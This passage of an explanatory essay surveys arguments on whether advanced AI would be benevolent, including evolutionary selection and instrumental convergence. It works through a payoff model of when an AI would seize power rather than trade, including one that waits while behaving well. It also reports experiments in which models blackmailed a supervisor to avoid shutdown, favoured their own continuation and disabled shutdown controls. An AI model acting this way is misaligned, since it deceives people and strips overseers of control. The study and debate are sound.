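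Boudry argued in a commentary on the paper that it overstated how close the danger was. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeders can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if an AI fails disastrously once in a million tasks, a test of 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of missing the problem. If that AI then performed ten million tasks a day, it would fail about ten times a day. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or did so by breaking into vulnerable computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities, but think the abilities could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

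In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders have always judged animals by their visible traits. He also denies that language models really deceive anyone. A moth whose wings mimic something else can survive and leave more offspring as a result, but he says that a language model's spread does not depend on whether it fools people. That is not always true. If users give higher ratings to assistants that flatter them, and a company uses those ratings to train or choose its next model, flattery will spread and users will have false beliefs, whether or not this counts as deception.

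Boudry nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides agree about what to do in the most dangerous case. He is somewhat reassured that parasites rarely wipe out the populations they live on. But parasites need their hosts, and feral AIs might be able to get electricity and computers without humans.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose a way to tell when an AI system is becoming capable of evolution. They would check whether it can

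- create new copies or instances of itself;
- pass on memories, code or other features;
- vary those features, for instance by rewriting its own instructions;
- come under selection, whether from market performance, rewards or attempts to shut it down;
- reach outside resources, such as websites and cloud computers.

A coding agent with internet access will not start a lineage if it cannot copy itself and loses its memory after each task. Rana and Singh want developers to record which AI versions descend from which, and to prevent AIs from acquiring cloud computing on their own. Müller and his co-authors had already proposed controls on replication. According to The Living Library, they also want to change selection pressures so that deception puts an AI at a disadvantage.

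### A single AI that rewrites itself

Natural selection requires a population. Hendrycks expects many AIs, since customers have different needs and several AIs can work on different tasks at once. But an AI that got far ahead of the rest and kept rewriting itself might have no competitors.

*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* (2026) uses simulations to argue that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce. There must still be a population with some variation, and an AI that replaces itself with one new version at a time does not form one. If the AI instead designed many possible successors and kept the best, it would be selecting among them as a breeder does, and its existing goals would determine what it selected for.

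*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses a simple model of such "agent-directed evolution". In each generation, individuals choose between two actions, only one of which lets them reproduce. Suppose the first action works in 80% of generations and the second in the other 20%. A lineage whose members all chose the first action would die out the first time that action failed. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest if 80% of its members choose the first action and 20% the second.

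If the first action works with probability p, and a fraction f of the lineage chooses it, the growth lost per generation is

R = p ln(p / f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

When p is 0.8 and f is 0.5, R is about 0.19, so the lineage grows on average by about 18% less per generation than it could.

Lo and Zhao compare three ways of reducing this loss. Natural selection alone can take arbitrarily long if well-adapted individuals are rare at the start. Individuals that learn and pass on what they learn adapt faster, if they learn well enough. They adapt faster still if they also produce several variants of themselves and keep the best one.

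Speed does not help if the agent is aiming at the wrong target. Suppose its test treats 50% as the ideal when the real ideal is 80%. The agent's scores will improve as it approaches 50%, but its real loss will approach 0.19. Trying more variants will only make it reach the wrong answer sooner. In the model, natural selection can eventually correct the error because it depends on real results, not test scores. But it favours whatever behaviour makes the lineage grow, which may not be what people want.

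Selection also has little effect over a few generations. With the 1.2 advantage from the earlier example, five generations would increase a variant's share only from 50% to 71%. Hendrycks notes that the effect depends on the number of generations, not the time they take, and that AIs might go through many in minutes. This is plausible if each generation makes a small change. But an AI could become far more intelligent than humans through a few large redesigns. The final AI's values would then depend mainly on the values its builders gave it and how it changed them, and neither Hall's argument nor Hendrycks's would help much in predicting the result. Boudry and Friederich also hold that a rapid takeoff of this kind would not be blind selection, though they accept that it could be dangerous for other reasons.

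### Humans and AI as a single evolutionary unit

Some biologists have considered whether humans and AIs might stop competing and evolve together. Complexity Digest's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) quotes a paper in which Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that the two could become so dependent on each other that selection would act on the combination. Rainey had considered this earlier, in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares such a union to the ancient merger of two microbes that produced complex cells, but calls the idea speculative.

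For selection to act on humans and AIs as a unit, they would have to succeed or fail together. Everyday use of AI would not be enough, because a company can replace its staff and keep its AI, or do the reverse. Even if humans and AIs evolved as a unit, they would not necessarily form a single mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what further organisation that would require.

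Such a merger might preserve humans without being good for them. One of the two ancient microbes became the mitochondria, which supply our cells with energy. Mitochondria are extremely numerous, but they have lost most of their genes and cannot live on their own. If selection acted on humans and AIs together, it would favour the kind of human that contributed most to the combination, and few people might choose to live that way.

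Hendrycks doubts that the partnership would last. He cites corals, which shelter algae that supply them with food, as an example of two very unequal species that benefit each other. Designers could try to create a similar relationship by building AIs that function properly only if humans are doing well. But he thinks AIs would be more efficient without people, so selection would favour any that found a way around this requirement.

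## Whether an AI's interest in survival would make it benevolent

An AI with no competitors would not undergo natural selection, but it could still have a reason to survive. If it needed people or feared them, it might treat them well to protect itself. Some writers conclude that any sufficiently intelligent AI will be benevolent, whatever its goals. They have to show that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to survive, and that this gives it a reason to be kind. The arguments for the first claim come mainly from people who think a reason to survive makes AI dangerous.

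### Survival as an instrumental goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made that case in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture on the paper, he imagines a robot that only wants to play chess:

1. The robot chooses whichever actions are most likely to achieve its goal.
2. If someone switches it off or destroys it, it will play no more chess.
3. It will therefore try to stop anyone from doing so.
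4. With more space, time, energy and matter, it could play more chess or play it better. It will therefore try to get them, and nothing in its goal tells it to care whom it hurts.

The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. Omohundro also expects the robot to protect its goal, because a robot that liked checkers too would play less chess. He calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

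*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) lists the ways an AI might get resources that belong to others: trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder. An AI that cared only about getting resources would use whichever worked best, so anyone arguing that its interest in survival would make it benevolent has to show that trade usually works best.

### Objections to the derivation

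In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but most people don't try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. A robot that only wants to bring you milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk.

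Gallow then supposes that a superintelligent AI's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, and asks what it would probably choose. If it has only two options, it is equally likely to prefer either. If it has more options, or faces a series of decisions, he finds that it is somewhat more likely to choose actions with predictable results, to keep its present desires, and to choose actions that lead to further choices.

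The last of these differs from a bias towards survival because it can make an AI more likely to risk death. Suppose the AI can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and that it gets the same choice again if it survives. Roulette can lead to many more choices than the safe option, so an AI with random desires is more likely to play, even though it has a one-in-six chance of dying each time.

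Gallow's calculations depend on an AI's desires being random, and he grants that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. An AI has to keep running to finish most tasks, so Omohundro's robot seems a better guide to the AIs people are building, at least when their tasks are long or open-ended.

The robot has only one goal, but Thorstad (2026) notes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an AI may have several, including respect for what humans want. Survival could help with one goal and conflict with another, so its usefulness for the first does not show that the AI would resist shutdown. Southan, Ward and Semler question a different step in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that the whole approach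 needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and questions whether the existing accounts support the alarming conclusions.

These objections make the chess robot less frightening, but they also weaken the argument for benevolence, because an AI that doesn't mind being switched off has no reason to treat people well in order to survive.

### Waser's argument from cooperation

The AI researcher Mark Waser accepts that AIs will have drives like those Omohundro describes, but in 2008 he argued that these drives would make them ethical. *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014) restates his argument that an agent with enough foresight will realise it can ignore others' interests only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". The agent can achieve more with help than without it, and a rational community helps members who behave well and punishes or shuns the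 rest. He concludes that the agent will be ethical in order to get help and avoid interference.

Waser regards cooperation as a stable attractor, a state that a system tends to return to. An agent that starts to cheat loses its partners' help, so it has a reason to stop. Slavery is not stable in this way, because slaves will leave if they can.

An interest in survival gives an AI a reason to be benevolent only if humans can do it some damage. Waser reports that Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman replied by asking what happens if the AI is too powerful for humans to threaten. He answers that many diverse minds do better than a single immense one, so sociability will eventually be the stronger drive even in an AI that nobody can threaten. He may be right about diversity, but the other minds need not be human, since an AI that wanted a variety of colleagues could build them.

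Waser concedes that even if self-interest would eventually make an AI benevolent, a poorly designed one could behave like a sociopath for long enough to do harm. He adds that humans are restrained by their moral sense, not their rationality. He therefore wants designers to give AIs emotions, such as guilt, that can overrule their calculations and that they cannot remove, and to make them averse to having no equals. These may be good ideas, but if designers have to carry them out, rational self-interest isn't enough to make an AI safe.

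### Instrumental and axiomatic benevolence

In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), the writer Lincoln Cannon describes Fox's distinction between two kinds of benevolence. An AI has instrumental benevolence if it treats people well because they can monitor, reward and punish it, and axiomatic benevolence if their welfare is one of its basic goals. Waser's rational agent has only the instrumental kind.

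Fox argues that superintelligence does not guarantee benevolence. People may be unable to monitor or punish a superintelligent AI, and only a few of the ways it might want to arrange the atoms of the universe would leave humans alive. Fox uses horses to show the limits of instrumental benevolence, which is treating others well because they are useful. People have fed and sheltered horses for thousands of years because they needed them, but the number of horses in the United States fell steeply once tractors and cars could do their work.

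Cannon objects that the animal rights movement is growing. This is a fair point about how powerful beings can treat weaker ones, but Waser needs to show that self-interest makes axiomatic benevolence unnecessary. People who campaign for horses do not fear them or expect anything in return. They care about the animals' welfare for its own sake, which suggests that axiomatic benevolence can develop.

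Cannon also doubts that a superintelligent AI would destroy the conditions that make its goal possible. However, an AI that wanted to win at chess could wipe out its opponents and still win by building new ones. Some goals do require people, but an AI could need people without wishing them well. An AI that wanted to cure as many cases of cancer as possible would need patients, so it would have a reason to make sure that people kept getting cancer.

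Cannon suggests that an AI too inflexible to revise its goals might not count as superintelligent. But an AI that can revise its goals could become more or less benevolent. He agrees with Fox that people should work to build benevolence into AI rather than assume it will emerge.

### When seizure pays better than trade

How long instrumental benevolence lasts depends on how strong each side is. Suppose that trading with people is worth 10 to an AI, and that seizing everything they have would be worth 100. If it tries and fails, people punish it, which costs it 50. If p is its chance of success, an attempt is worth on average

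100p − 50(1 − p) = 150p − 50

This is more than 10 when p is above 60/150, or 40%. More generally, if trade is worth T, seizure is worth S and failure costs C, seizure pays when p is greater than

(T + C) / (S + C)

Changing one number at a time moves the threshold as follows:

| Change | Seizure pays when the chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| None | 40% |
| Trade is worth 40 | 60% |
| Failure costs 200 | 70% |
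| Trade is worth nothing | 33% |
| Seizure is worth 1,000 | 6% |

People can therefore make an attack less attractive by offering more in trade or by punishing failure more harshly. But an AI that is certain to succeed has no punishment to fear, so it will trade only if trade is worth at least as much as seizure. Self-improvement would tend to raise the AI's chance of success, p, and it might also lower the value of trade, T, since an AI that can do everything people can has less to buy from them.

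If the AI expected to grow stronger, it would do better to wait even after its chance of success passed 40%, because an attempt is worth 17.5 at 45% and 92.5 at 95%. In the meantime, it would keep trading honestly. People could watch it behave well for years after seizure had become worthwhile, and they would learn little from this about what it was going to do. A successful seizure would also leave nobody to retaliate, whereas a cheat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has to face the same partner again.

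An AI that cared about people would count the harm that a successful seizure does to them as a loss, H. Success would then be worth 100 − H instead of 100. If H is 90 or more, seizure is never better than trade, even if it is certain to work. The AI would have the same reason to leave people alone after they could no longer punish it.

### Whether a powerful AI would spare people because it is cheap

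Alexey Turchin, who works on AI safety, argues in *Message to Any Future AI* (2021) that an AI with nothing to fear from people might still spare them because doing so would take so few of its resources. He addresses the paper to AIs, hoping they will read it early in their development. He calls benevolence, or at least a good imitation of it, a convergent subgoal, meaning one that is useful for almost any final goal.

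An AI that controlled a galaxy could give people a millionth of its resources, and they would have the energy of 100,000 stars. The gift would protect the AI against some unlikely disasters. For example, the AI might be in a simulation whose creators are testing whether it is kind to humans. If the AI's success is proportional to its resources, the gift is worth making if it raises the AI's chance of survival by more than about one in a million. Turchin offers around 40 such arguments, many of which resemble Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God.

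Such arguments can often support the opposite conclusion too. The simulation's creators might be looking for a ruthless AI. Turchin replies that the cases are not symmetrical, because killing everyone is irreversible, whereas an AI that spares people can change its mind later. He also thinks the AI could make the risk of keeping people alive as small as it liked.

That may be true of an AI that controls a galaxy, but one that is just starting out is more vulnerable. If it leaves people free and there is a 1% chance that they will destroy it, its expected loss from that risk alone is 10,000 times what it would lose by giving up a millionth of its resources. Turchin calls an AI at this stage a "Young AI" and considers it the most dangerous type, partly because people will probably try to stop it.

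Waser's argument applies best to an AI that people could easily defeat, and Turchin's to one that they can no longer harm. An AI that grew from the first kind into the second might pass through a period when it had a good chance of winning a conflict with people but still saw them as a threat. Neither argument gives it much reason to be kind during that period. Turchin suggests that it could deal with the threat without killing anyone. It could, for instance, take away people's computers and weapons, but people would lose their freedom.

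### Law and contracts

In *Chalmers Reply #2*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes strong legal enforcement of retirement and bequest contracts. This would let older generations save for their later years and pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. If the younger generations included AIs, the AIs would hesitate to break these contracts because doing so might weaken the contract law their own society depended on. Hanson concedes that this may not work in every scenario, but he thinks it would be easier and safer than Chalmers's ideal of proving that AIs, and any AIs they create, will always have benign values.

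Chalmers answers that AI more intelligent than any human may gain little from law or from contracts with people. Hanson's proposal does have an advantage over ordinary punishment, because if breaking contracts with humans would damage contract law in general, the AIs would suffer even if their seizure succeeded. But they might be able to break contracts with humans and still enforce contracts among themselves. In the nineteenth century, the United States broke many of its treaties with Native American nations, while its citizens went on enforcing contracts with one another.

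AIs might not have to break the law to harm humans. A reader of Hanson's post imagines 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and causes fires. Ten billion humans could not outvote them. The AIs offer to subsidise oxygen for everyone who already needs it, but humans born later will have to pay the market price.

Omohundro also wants laws that apply to AIs, but only alongside cooperative goals. He mentions that a criminal AI might agree to add respect for the law to its goals to avoid imprisonment. Since AIs tend to protect their goals, it might then keep obeying the law after the threat had gone. This would require people to have enough power to imprison the AI and some way to check that its goals had really changed.

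### Self-preservation in current models

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) holds that the safety concern remains despite recent philosophical criticisms, but that they change what the evidence has to show. In experiments, language models have sometimes acted to avoid shutdown or replacement, though researchers disagree about why.

Thorstad describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails revealing that a supervisor was planning to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Waser's argument ought to apply to a model in this position, since people can easily switch it off or retrain it, but the model tried to prevent the shutdown with a threat.

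Another experiment, by the research group Palisade, found that some models interfered with a shutdown that would have interrupted a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated the cause in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025). They built a similar test, in which a model learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut it down before it could submit its answers. They counted it as compliant only if it immediately asked for the problem anyway. Over 1,000 runs for each version, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied

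- 7% of the time with the original instructions;
- 84% of the time when the instructions warned it about the shutdown and told it to comply;
- 100% of the time when they added that this took priority over everything else;
- 100% of the time when they also said that a newer model would replace it.

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time with the clearer instructions. The DeepMind team concluded that the models had been trying to finish the maths, not to survive. Much of the models' written reasoning supported this conclusion. In a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply with the original instructions, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

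This result counts against an innate survival drive, but Omohundro never predicted one. His chess robot resists being switched off only because its goal is to play chess. The model that resisted shutdown to finish its maths behaved in much the same way, and it stopped resisting when its instructions explicitly counteracted the tendency. Readers of the post disagreed about how worrying this was. Some thought that any AI with a task would reach the same conclusion about shutdown, so the danger would grow as AIs took on longer tasks. Others replied that if an AI gets its goals from its instructions, people can put limits in the instructions too. They worried more about goals that an AI would keep between conversations.

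Confusion about instructions does not explain all of this behavior. One reader pointed to Anthropic's finding that most models in its blackmail experiment still chose blackmail when they had no explicit goal and their replacement would share their aims. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning and doubts about whether the scenario was real. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) reports that models under threat chose risky actions about as often when the experimenters stopped listing those actions as options.

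Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible". The rating means that some evidence supports self-preservation but has significant flaws, not that self-preservation is unlikely. None of the studies gave strong grounds for predicting how models behave in real use. Thorstad adds that a model that resists shutdown to finish some maths would not necessarily resist it if its actions were going to cause a catastrophe, because many of its other goals would count against causing one.

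Newer experiments are designed to avoid some of these problems. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace one AI system with another that was slightly better on average. Each model answered twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement, with the same test scores both times. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system when playing that system but recommended replacing it when playing the new one.

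The rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, and 13 of the 23 models exceeded 40%. A model might have been arguing for whichever side it was on, so Migliarini and colleagues also asked for a neutral opinion. In the most biased models, the answers given as the replacement mostly agreed with the neutral ones, while those given as the threatened system often did not. Most of the bias therefore appeared in the role that faced replacement, but the test cannot distinguish a wish to survive from loyalty to an assigned part.

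One of OpenAI's models showed less bias when it reasoned at greater length, with its rate falling from 69.8% to 37.9%. But longer reasoning also sometimes led models to notice that they were being tested, so the drop may not mean that better reasoning makes models more impartial. A low rate was also not always a sign of good judgement. When the researchers used real models and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by almost any rival, including some with lower scores.

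*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on ordinary office and computing jobs, such as keeping a cloud service from running out of money. Each job had an approved method and a tempting shortcut, which in most versions was against the rules. Some shortcuts involved disabling shutdown controls or taking another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

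Models took a forbidden shortcut in 4 of 210 runs when the approved method worked, and in 37 of 210 when the experimenters blocked it. This fits the trading example, in which an AI has more reason to seize things when cooperation gets it nothing. But raising the stakes of the job made no difference, although the example predicts that it should if higher stakes make the shortcut more valuable. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign that the models were planning strategically against their users. In a small follow-up with the two Gemini models, they kept the approved method blocked, and the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when the models had an approved way to report that they were stuck.

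## Whether reasoning well requires acting morally

An AI that treats people well because it needs or fears them may stop when it no longer needs or fears them. It would be more dependable if it understood why it ought to treat them well and acted on this understanding. Tipler believes every true AI will do this. His argument starts from what it takes to do science and doesn't depend on how the universe ends.

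### Tipler's argument from honesty

Tipler relies on *Cargo Cult Science* (1974), a speech by the physicist Richard Feynman. Feynman described South Sea islanders who had seen aircraft bring supplies during the war and wanted more. They made runways, lit fires along them and put a man in a wooden hut with pieces of wood on his head like headphones, but no aircraft came. Feynman thought that much research imitates science in the same way but lacks "a kind of utter honesty", which requires scientists to report everything that might make their results invalid, including other possible explanations.

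Tipler's argument has five steps:

1. Scientists can find the truth only if they are honest in Feynman's sense.
2. Feynman's rules are moral commands, so science depends on an ethical system.
3. Rational thought in general depends on the same system.
4. A human-level AI has to think rationally, so it must have this ethical system. Without it, the program "would not be an AI at all".
5. Destroying other rational beings would make this kind of honesty impossible, so AIs will not destroy humanity.

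Feynman's "first principle", however, is that you must not fool yourself. His example is the charge on the electron, which Robert Millikan measured slightly too low. Later physicists got gradually higher values until they settled on the right one. They looked harder for mistakes when a result was far above Millikan's than when it was close to his. As Feynman tells it, they fooled themselves without lying to anyone. He also thought that scientists should not fool the public, but he called this "not essential to the science". He left personal matters such as cheating on your wife to "you and your rabbi".

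People can follow a rule for finding the truth and still lie to others. Feynman worked on the Manhattan Project, where physicists had to be honest with each other about their measurements. They hid the project from almost everyone else, and the bombs they built killed more than 100,000 people.

The argument would be better if it started from the fact that science is a joint effort. Feynman wanted scientists to report their doubts so that others could judge their work, and even a brilliant mind can overlook its own mistakes. So an AI that wants the truth may have a reason to keep some critics around and be honest with them. But its critics could be other AIs, and it could tell them the truth about its experiments while lying to everyone else about its plans.

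Feynman's rules also bind only those who want the truth. The writer Gwern Branwen made this point online soon after Tipler's paper appeared. Gwern wrote that looking both ways is part of crossing a street rationally, but nobody concludes that it is a universal moral principle. People do it because they want to reach the other side alive. Similarly, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips will need accurate beliefs about steel, and it will follow Feynman's rules as far as it must to get them.

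Gwern also challenged Tipler to find any morality in AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally rational agent. AIXI considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives each a weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits. It discards the hypotheses that conflict with its observations and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward according to the rest. It never ignores unwelcome evidence, so it cannot fool itself as the physicists did. Yet the reward can be anything, including other people's pain. Nobody can build AIXI, since it would need unlimited computing power, and another reader doubted that anything like it would work. AIXI still bears on Tipler's claim that morality is built into rationality, because it is a well-known definition of rationality that contains no morality.

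The last step does not follow either. Killing people is not a way of lying to them, and an AI that had killed everyone could still be honest with other AIs. Gwern objected that if honesty requires other minds, it cannot be a rule for all rational beings, because a mind alone could still reason.

Tipler supports his case by asking what a computer program is "but a series of imperative sentences". But an imperative such as "add these two numbers" isn't a moral one. A defender of Tipler replied to Gwern that individuals can go rogue, but life as a whole cannot choose to wipe itself out. This reply again relies on Tipler's cosmology. It also gives up the claim that ethics would restrain every AI, and the life that survived might not be human.

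Chalmers describes an AI that values scientific progress but is neutral about whether humans exist. This AI would satisfy most of what Tipler asks for and, as described, could be a perfectly honest scientist, but Chalmers thinks we could not expect to survive alongside it in the long run.

### Hume and Kant

Tipler's argument is part of a much older dispute. David Hume held that a being can have any values, however rational it is. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right, and if more intelligent minds are also more rational, then an intelligence explosion would bring what Chalmers calls a "morality explosion".

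This result holds only if intelligence brings rationality and rationality brings morality. Chalmers points out that Kant may have meant a special sort of rationality that already includes morality. If so, an AI could become much better at physics and strategy without becoming more rational in Kant's sense.

He adds that intelligence could affect an AI's values without making them more moral. Awret gives the example of AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machines", which can rewrite their own values. Awret classifies the machines as Kantian because they connect morality with rationality, though he allows that they might decide to rid the planet of biological life. The Kantian view also has a practical drawback. If people gave an AI good values, a more intelligent successor might reject those values as irrational.

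Chalmers leans towards Hume. He accepts that engineers can build systems whose goals are separate from their reasoning, at least in simple cases. He doubts that all AIs will work this way, and he is not sure that humans do.

### The case for orthogonality

A chess program searches for moves that lead to a high score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the program will search just as skilfully for ways to lose. The orthogonality thesis is based on the same idea, that reasoning finds ways to reach a goal but the goal itself has to come from something else.

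Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, finds support for the thesis in how companies train AI. In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward, and the system learns to maximize it. They can choose almost any reward, provided that the system gets it often enough to learn from. Some systems have become expert at pursuing rewards that make no sense, such as video game points they can collect by going in circles forever. Dung considers it an open question whether training on such a wide variety of rewards could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If only certain rewards could, intelligence would put some limits on goals.

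An AI's goals might also change later, as it reflects on them. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) thinks that reflection would rarely change them, for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot protects its goal. A paperclip maximiser that wondered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal would compare the two by the number of paperclips each would produce, because it has no other standard.

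The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see past its narrow standard to a more fundamental one. Häggström answered that if it did, making paperclips had never been its final goal; its goal must have been to make them only until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that a final goal like making paperclips can be stable, which his opponents deny.

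He also describes a case where the machine would change its goal. A stronger AI captures the machine and can read its code. If the machine refuses to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, the stronger AI will destroy the machine and every paperclip it can find. If the machine agrees, it will get a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, the size of a mountain. The machine works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal.

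*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses cases like this to distinguish two versions of the thesis. The strong version is that in any environment, almost any goal is compatible with almost any level of intelligence. The weak version is that for almost any combination of goal and intelligence level, there is some environment where the two are compatible. The threat is a counterexample only to the strong version. It doesn't show that reasoning well requires acting morally, since the machine would have agreed just as readily if its captor had wanted to cut down every forest.

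### Whether an intelligent AI would reconsider its goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) argue that the usual case for fearing superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses. An AI that escaped human control would need general intelligence, meaning abilities like ours but greater. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill in achieving a given goal. Humans, who have general intelligence, can think about their goals and change them. Someone brought up to believe that the purpose of life was to count grains of sand might come to doubt it. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a superintelligence could not do the same.

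Müller and Cannon also imagine an AI whose goal is to win at Go. People who fear AI expect it to realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone might improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also realise that killing everyone is bad, or that it is better to keep promises. They think it is arbitrary to suppose that its insights would not extend to ethics.

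Häggström replies that the AI could consider those ideas. But if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it would conclude that killing everyone is not bad. If "bad" means something else, such as causing more suffering than pleasure, it could agree that killing everyone is bad and still not care. Dung also distinguishes understanding from motivation. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than any human without wanting to act on them.

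The best evidence for Müller and Cannon's view is that humans change even their deepest goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody reasons their way out of. This seems doubtful, since people have starved themselves to death for political causes. But Müller and Cannon note that we often reconsider a goal when it conflicts with another one. Someone who loves both money and their children may decide to work less. A machine that cared only about paperclips would have no second goal to create such a conflict.

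Their argument therefore applies better to an AI with many loosely connected goals, which might well revise some of them. The revisions would depend on its other goals. People have given up ambition out of kindness, and the reverse. Müller and Cannon accept that an AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly, and they do not conclude that AI is safe.

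*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects to orthogonality on biological grounds. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve organisms' needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this view, intelligence and values are never fully separate, and stories about paperclip maximisers are highly unrealistic. This may be right about animals, but the values that evolved are those that helped the animal itself, and they can be bad for others, as a spider's are for flies.

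More promisingly, the philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suspects that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant facts depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, it would be hard to remove an AI's moral sense "without serious impairment" of its general intelligence. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is only a claim about what is possible, but it would mean that superintelligent AIs are moral by default. Researchers can test this idea, unlike most claims in this debate.

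### Whether knowing what is right is enough

Häggström identifies three claims that would together make any superintelligence moral:

- There are objective moral truths (moral realism).
- A sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them (a strong form of moral internalism).

Dung calls this combination a "tall order", though he thinks it might be true. He cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower. The combination is therefore not a safe assumption, although the survey doesn't measure how likely it is to be true.

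Many internalists also hold weaker views than the argument needs. Some believe moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or rational in practical matters, and a superintelligence might be neither. Others believe moral judgements always motivate but that other motives can outweigh them. On this view, an AI could have a motive to spare people and a stronger motive to make paperclips.

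Dung argues that even the strongest kind of internalism, on which genuine moral judgements come with motivation, would not rule out a superintelligence that kills people. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strong internalist could accept that this had happened and say that the AI had not made a genuine moral judgement.

Whether a moral AI would be safe for humans also depends on what the moral truth requires. Häggström recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's point that, if only the total amount of pleasure matters, a perfectly moral superintelligence would turn as much matter as it could into whatever arrangement produced the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are very unlikely to be that arrangement. Bostrom suggested as a compromise that the AI leave us the Milky Way and convert the rest of the accessible universe. Müller and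 Cannon reply that if extinction were the best outcome, we should probably not call it a risk. They may be right, but the AI would still not be safe for humans.

### Deriving morality from agency

Some followers of Kant try to avoid relying on independent moral facts. They argue that anyone who acts at all is already committed to morality. Alan Gewirth gave the most explicit version in *Reason and Morality* (1978). Put in the first person, it goes roughly like this:

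1. I act for purposes that I consider good.
2. I cannot act without some freedom and well-being, so I must consider these good as well.
3. I must therefore claim a right to them.
4. My only basis for this claim is that I am an agent with purposes. Every other agent has the same basis, so I must accept that they have the same right.

If this argument works, an AI that harms people contradicts itself. Its weakest step is from needing something to having a right to it. A chess player may need her queen to carry out her plan, but she doesn't think her opponent has a duty not to take it. An AI could likewise think "I need my freedom, and you need yours" and see only a conflict of interests.

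In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard argues that acting requires more than giving in to the strongest impulse. To make an action their own, agents must unify themselves by acting on a principle. She thinks only moral principles can unify them properly, so someone who is not guided by moral principles is, to that extent, failing to act.

David Enoch answered arguments of this kind in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). Even if Korsgaard is right about what counts as an agent, someone can reply that they are happy to be a "shmagent", which is very much like an agent but doesn't aim to unify itself in the way she describes. A shmagent still makes plans and carries them out. To show that it is making a mistake, Korsgaard would need a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, and the definition of agency cannot provide one. Enoch compares agency to chess. You may not count as playing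 chess unless you aim at checkmate, but this gives you a reason to aim at it only if you have a reason to play.

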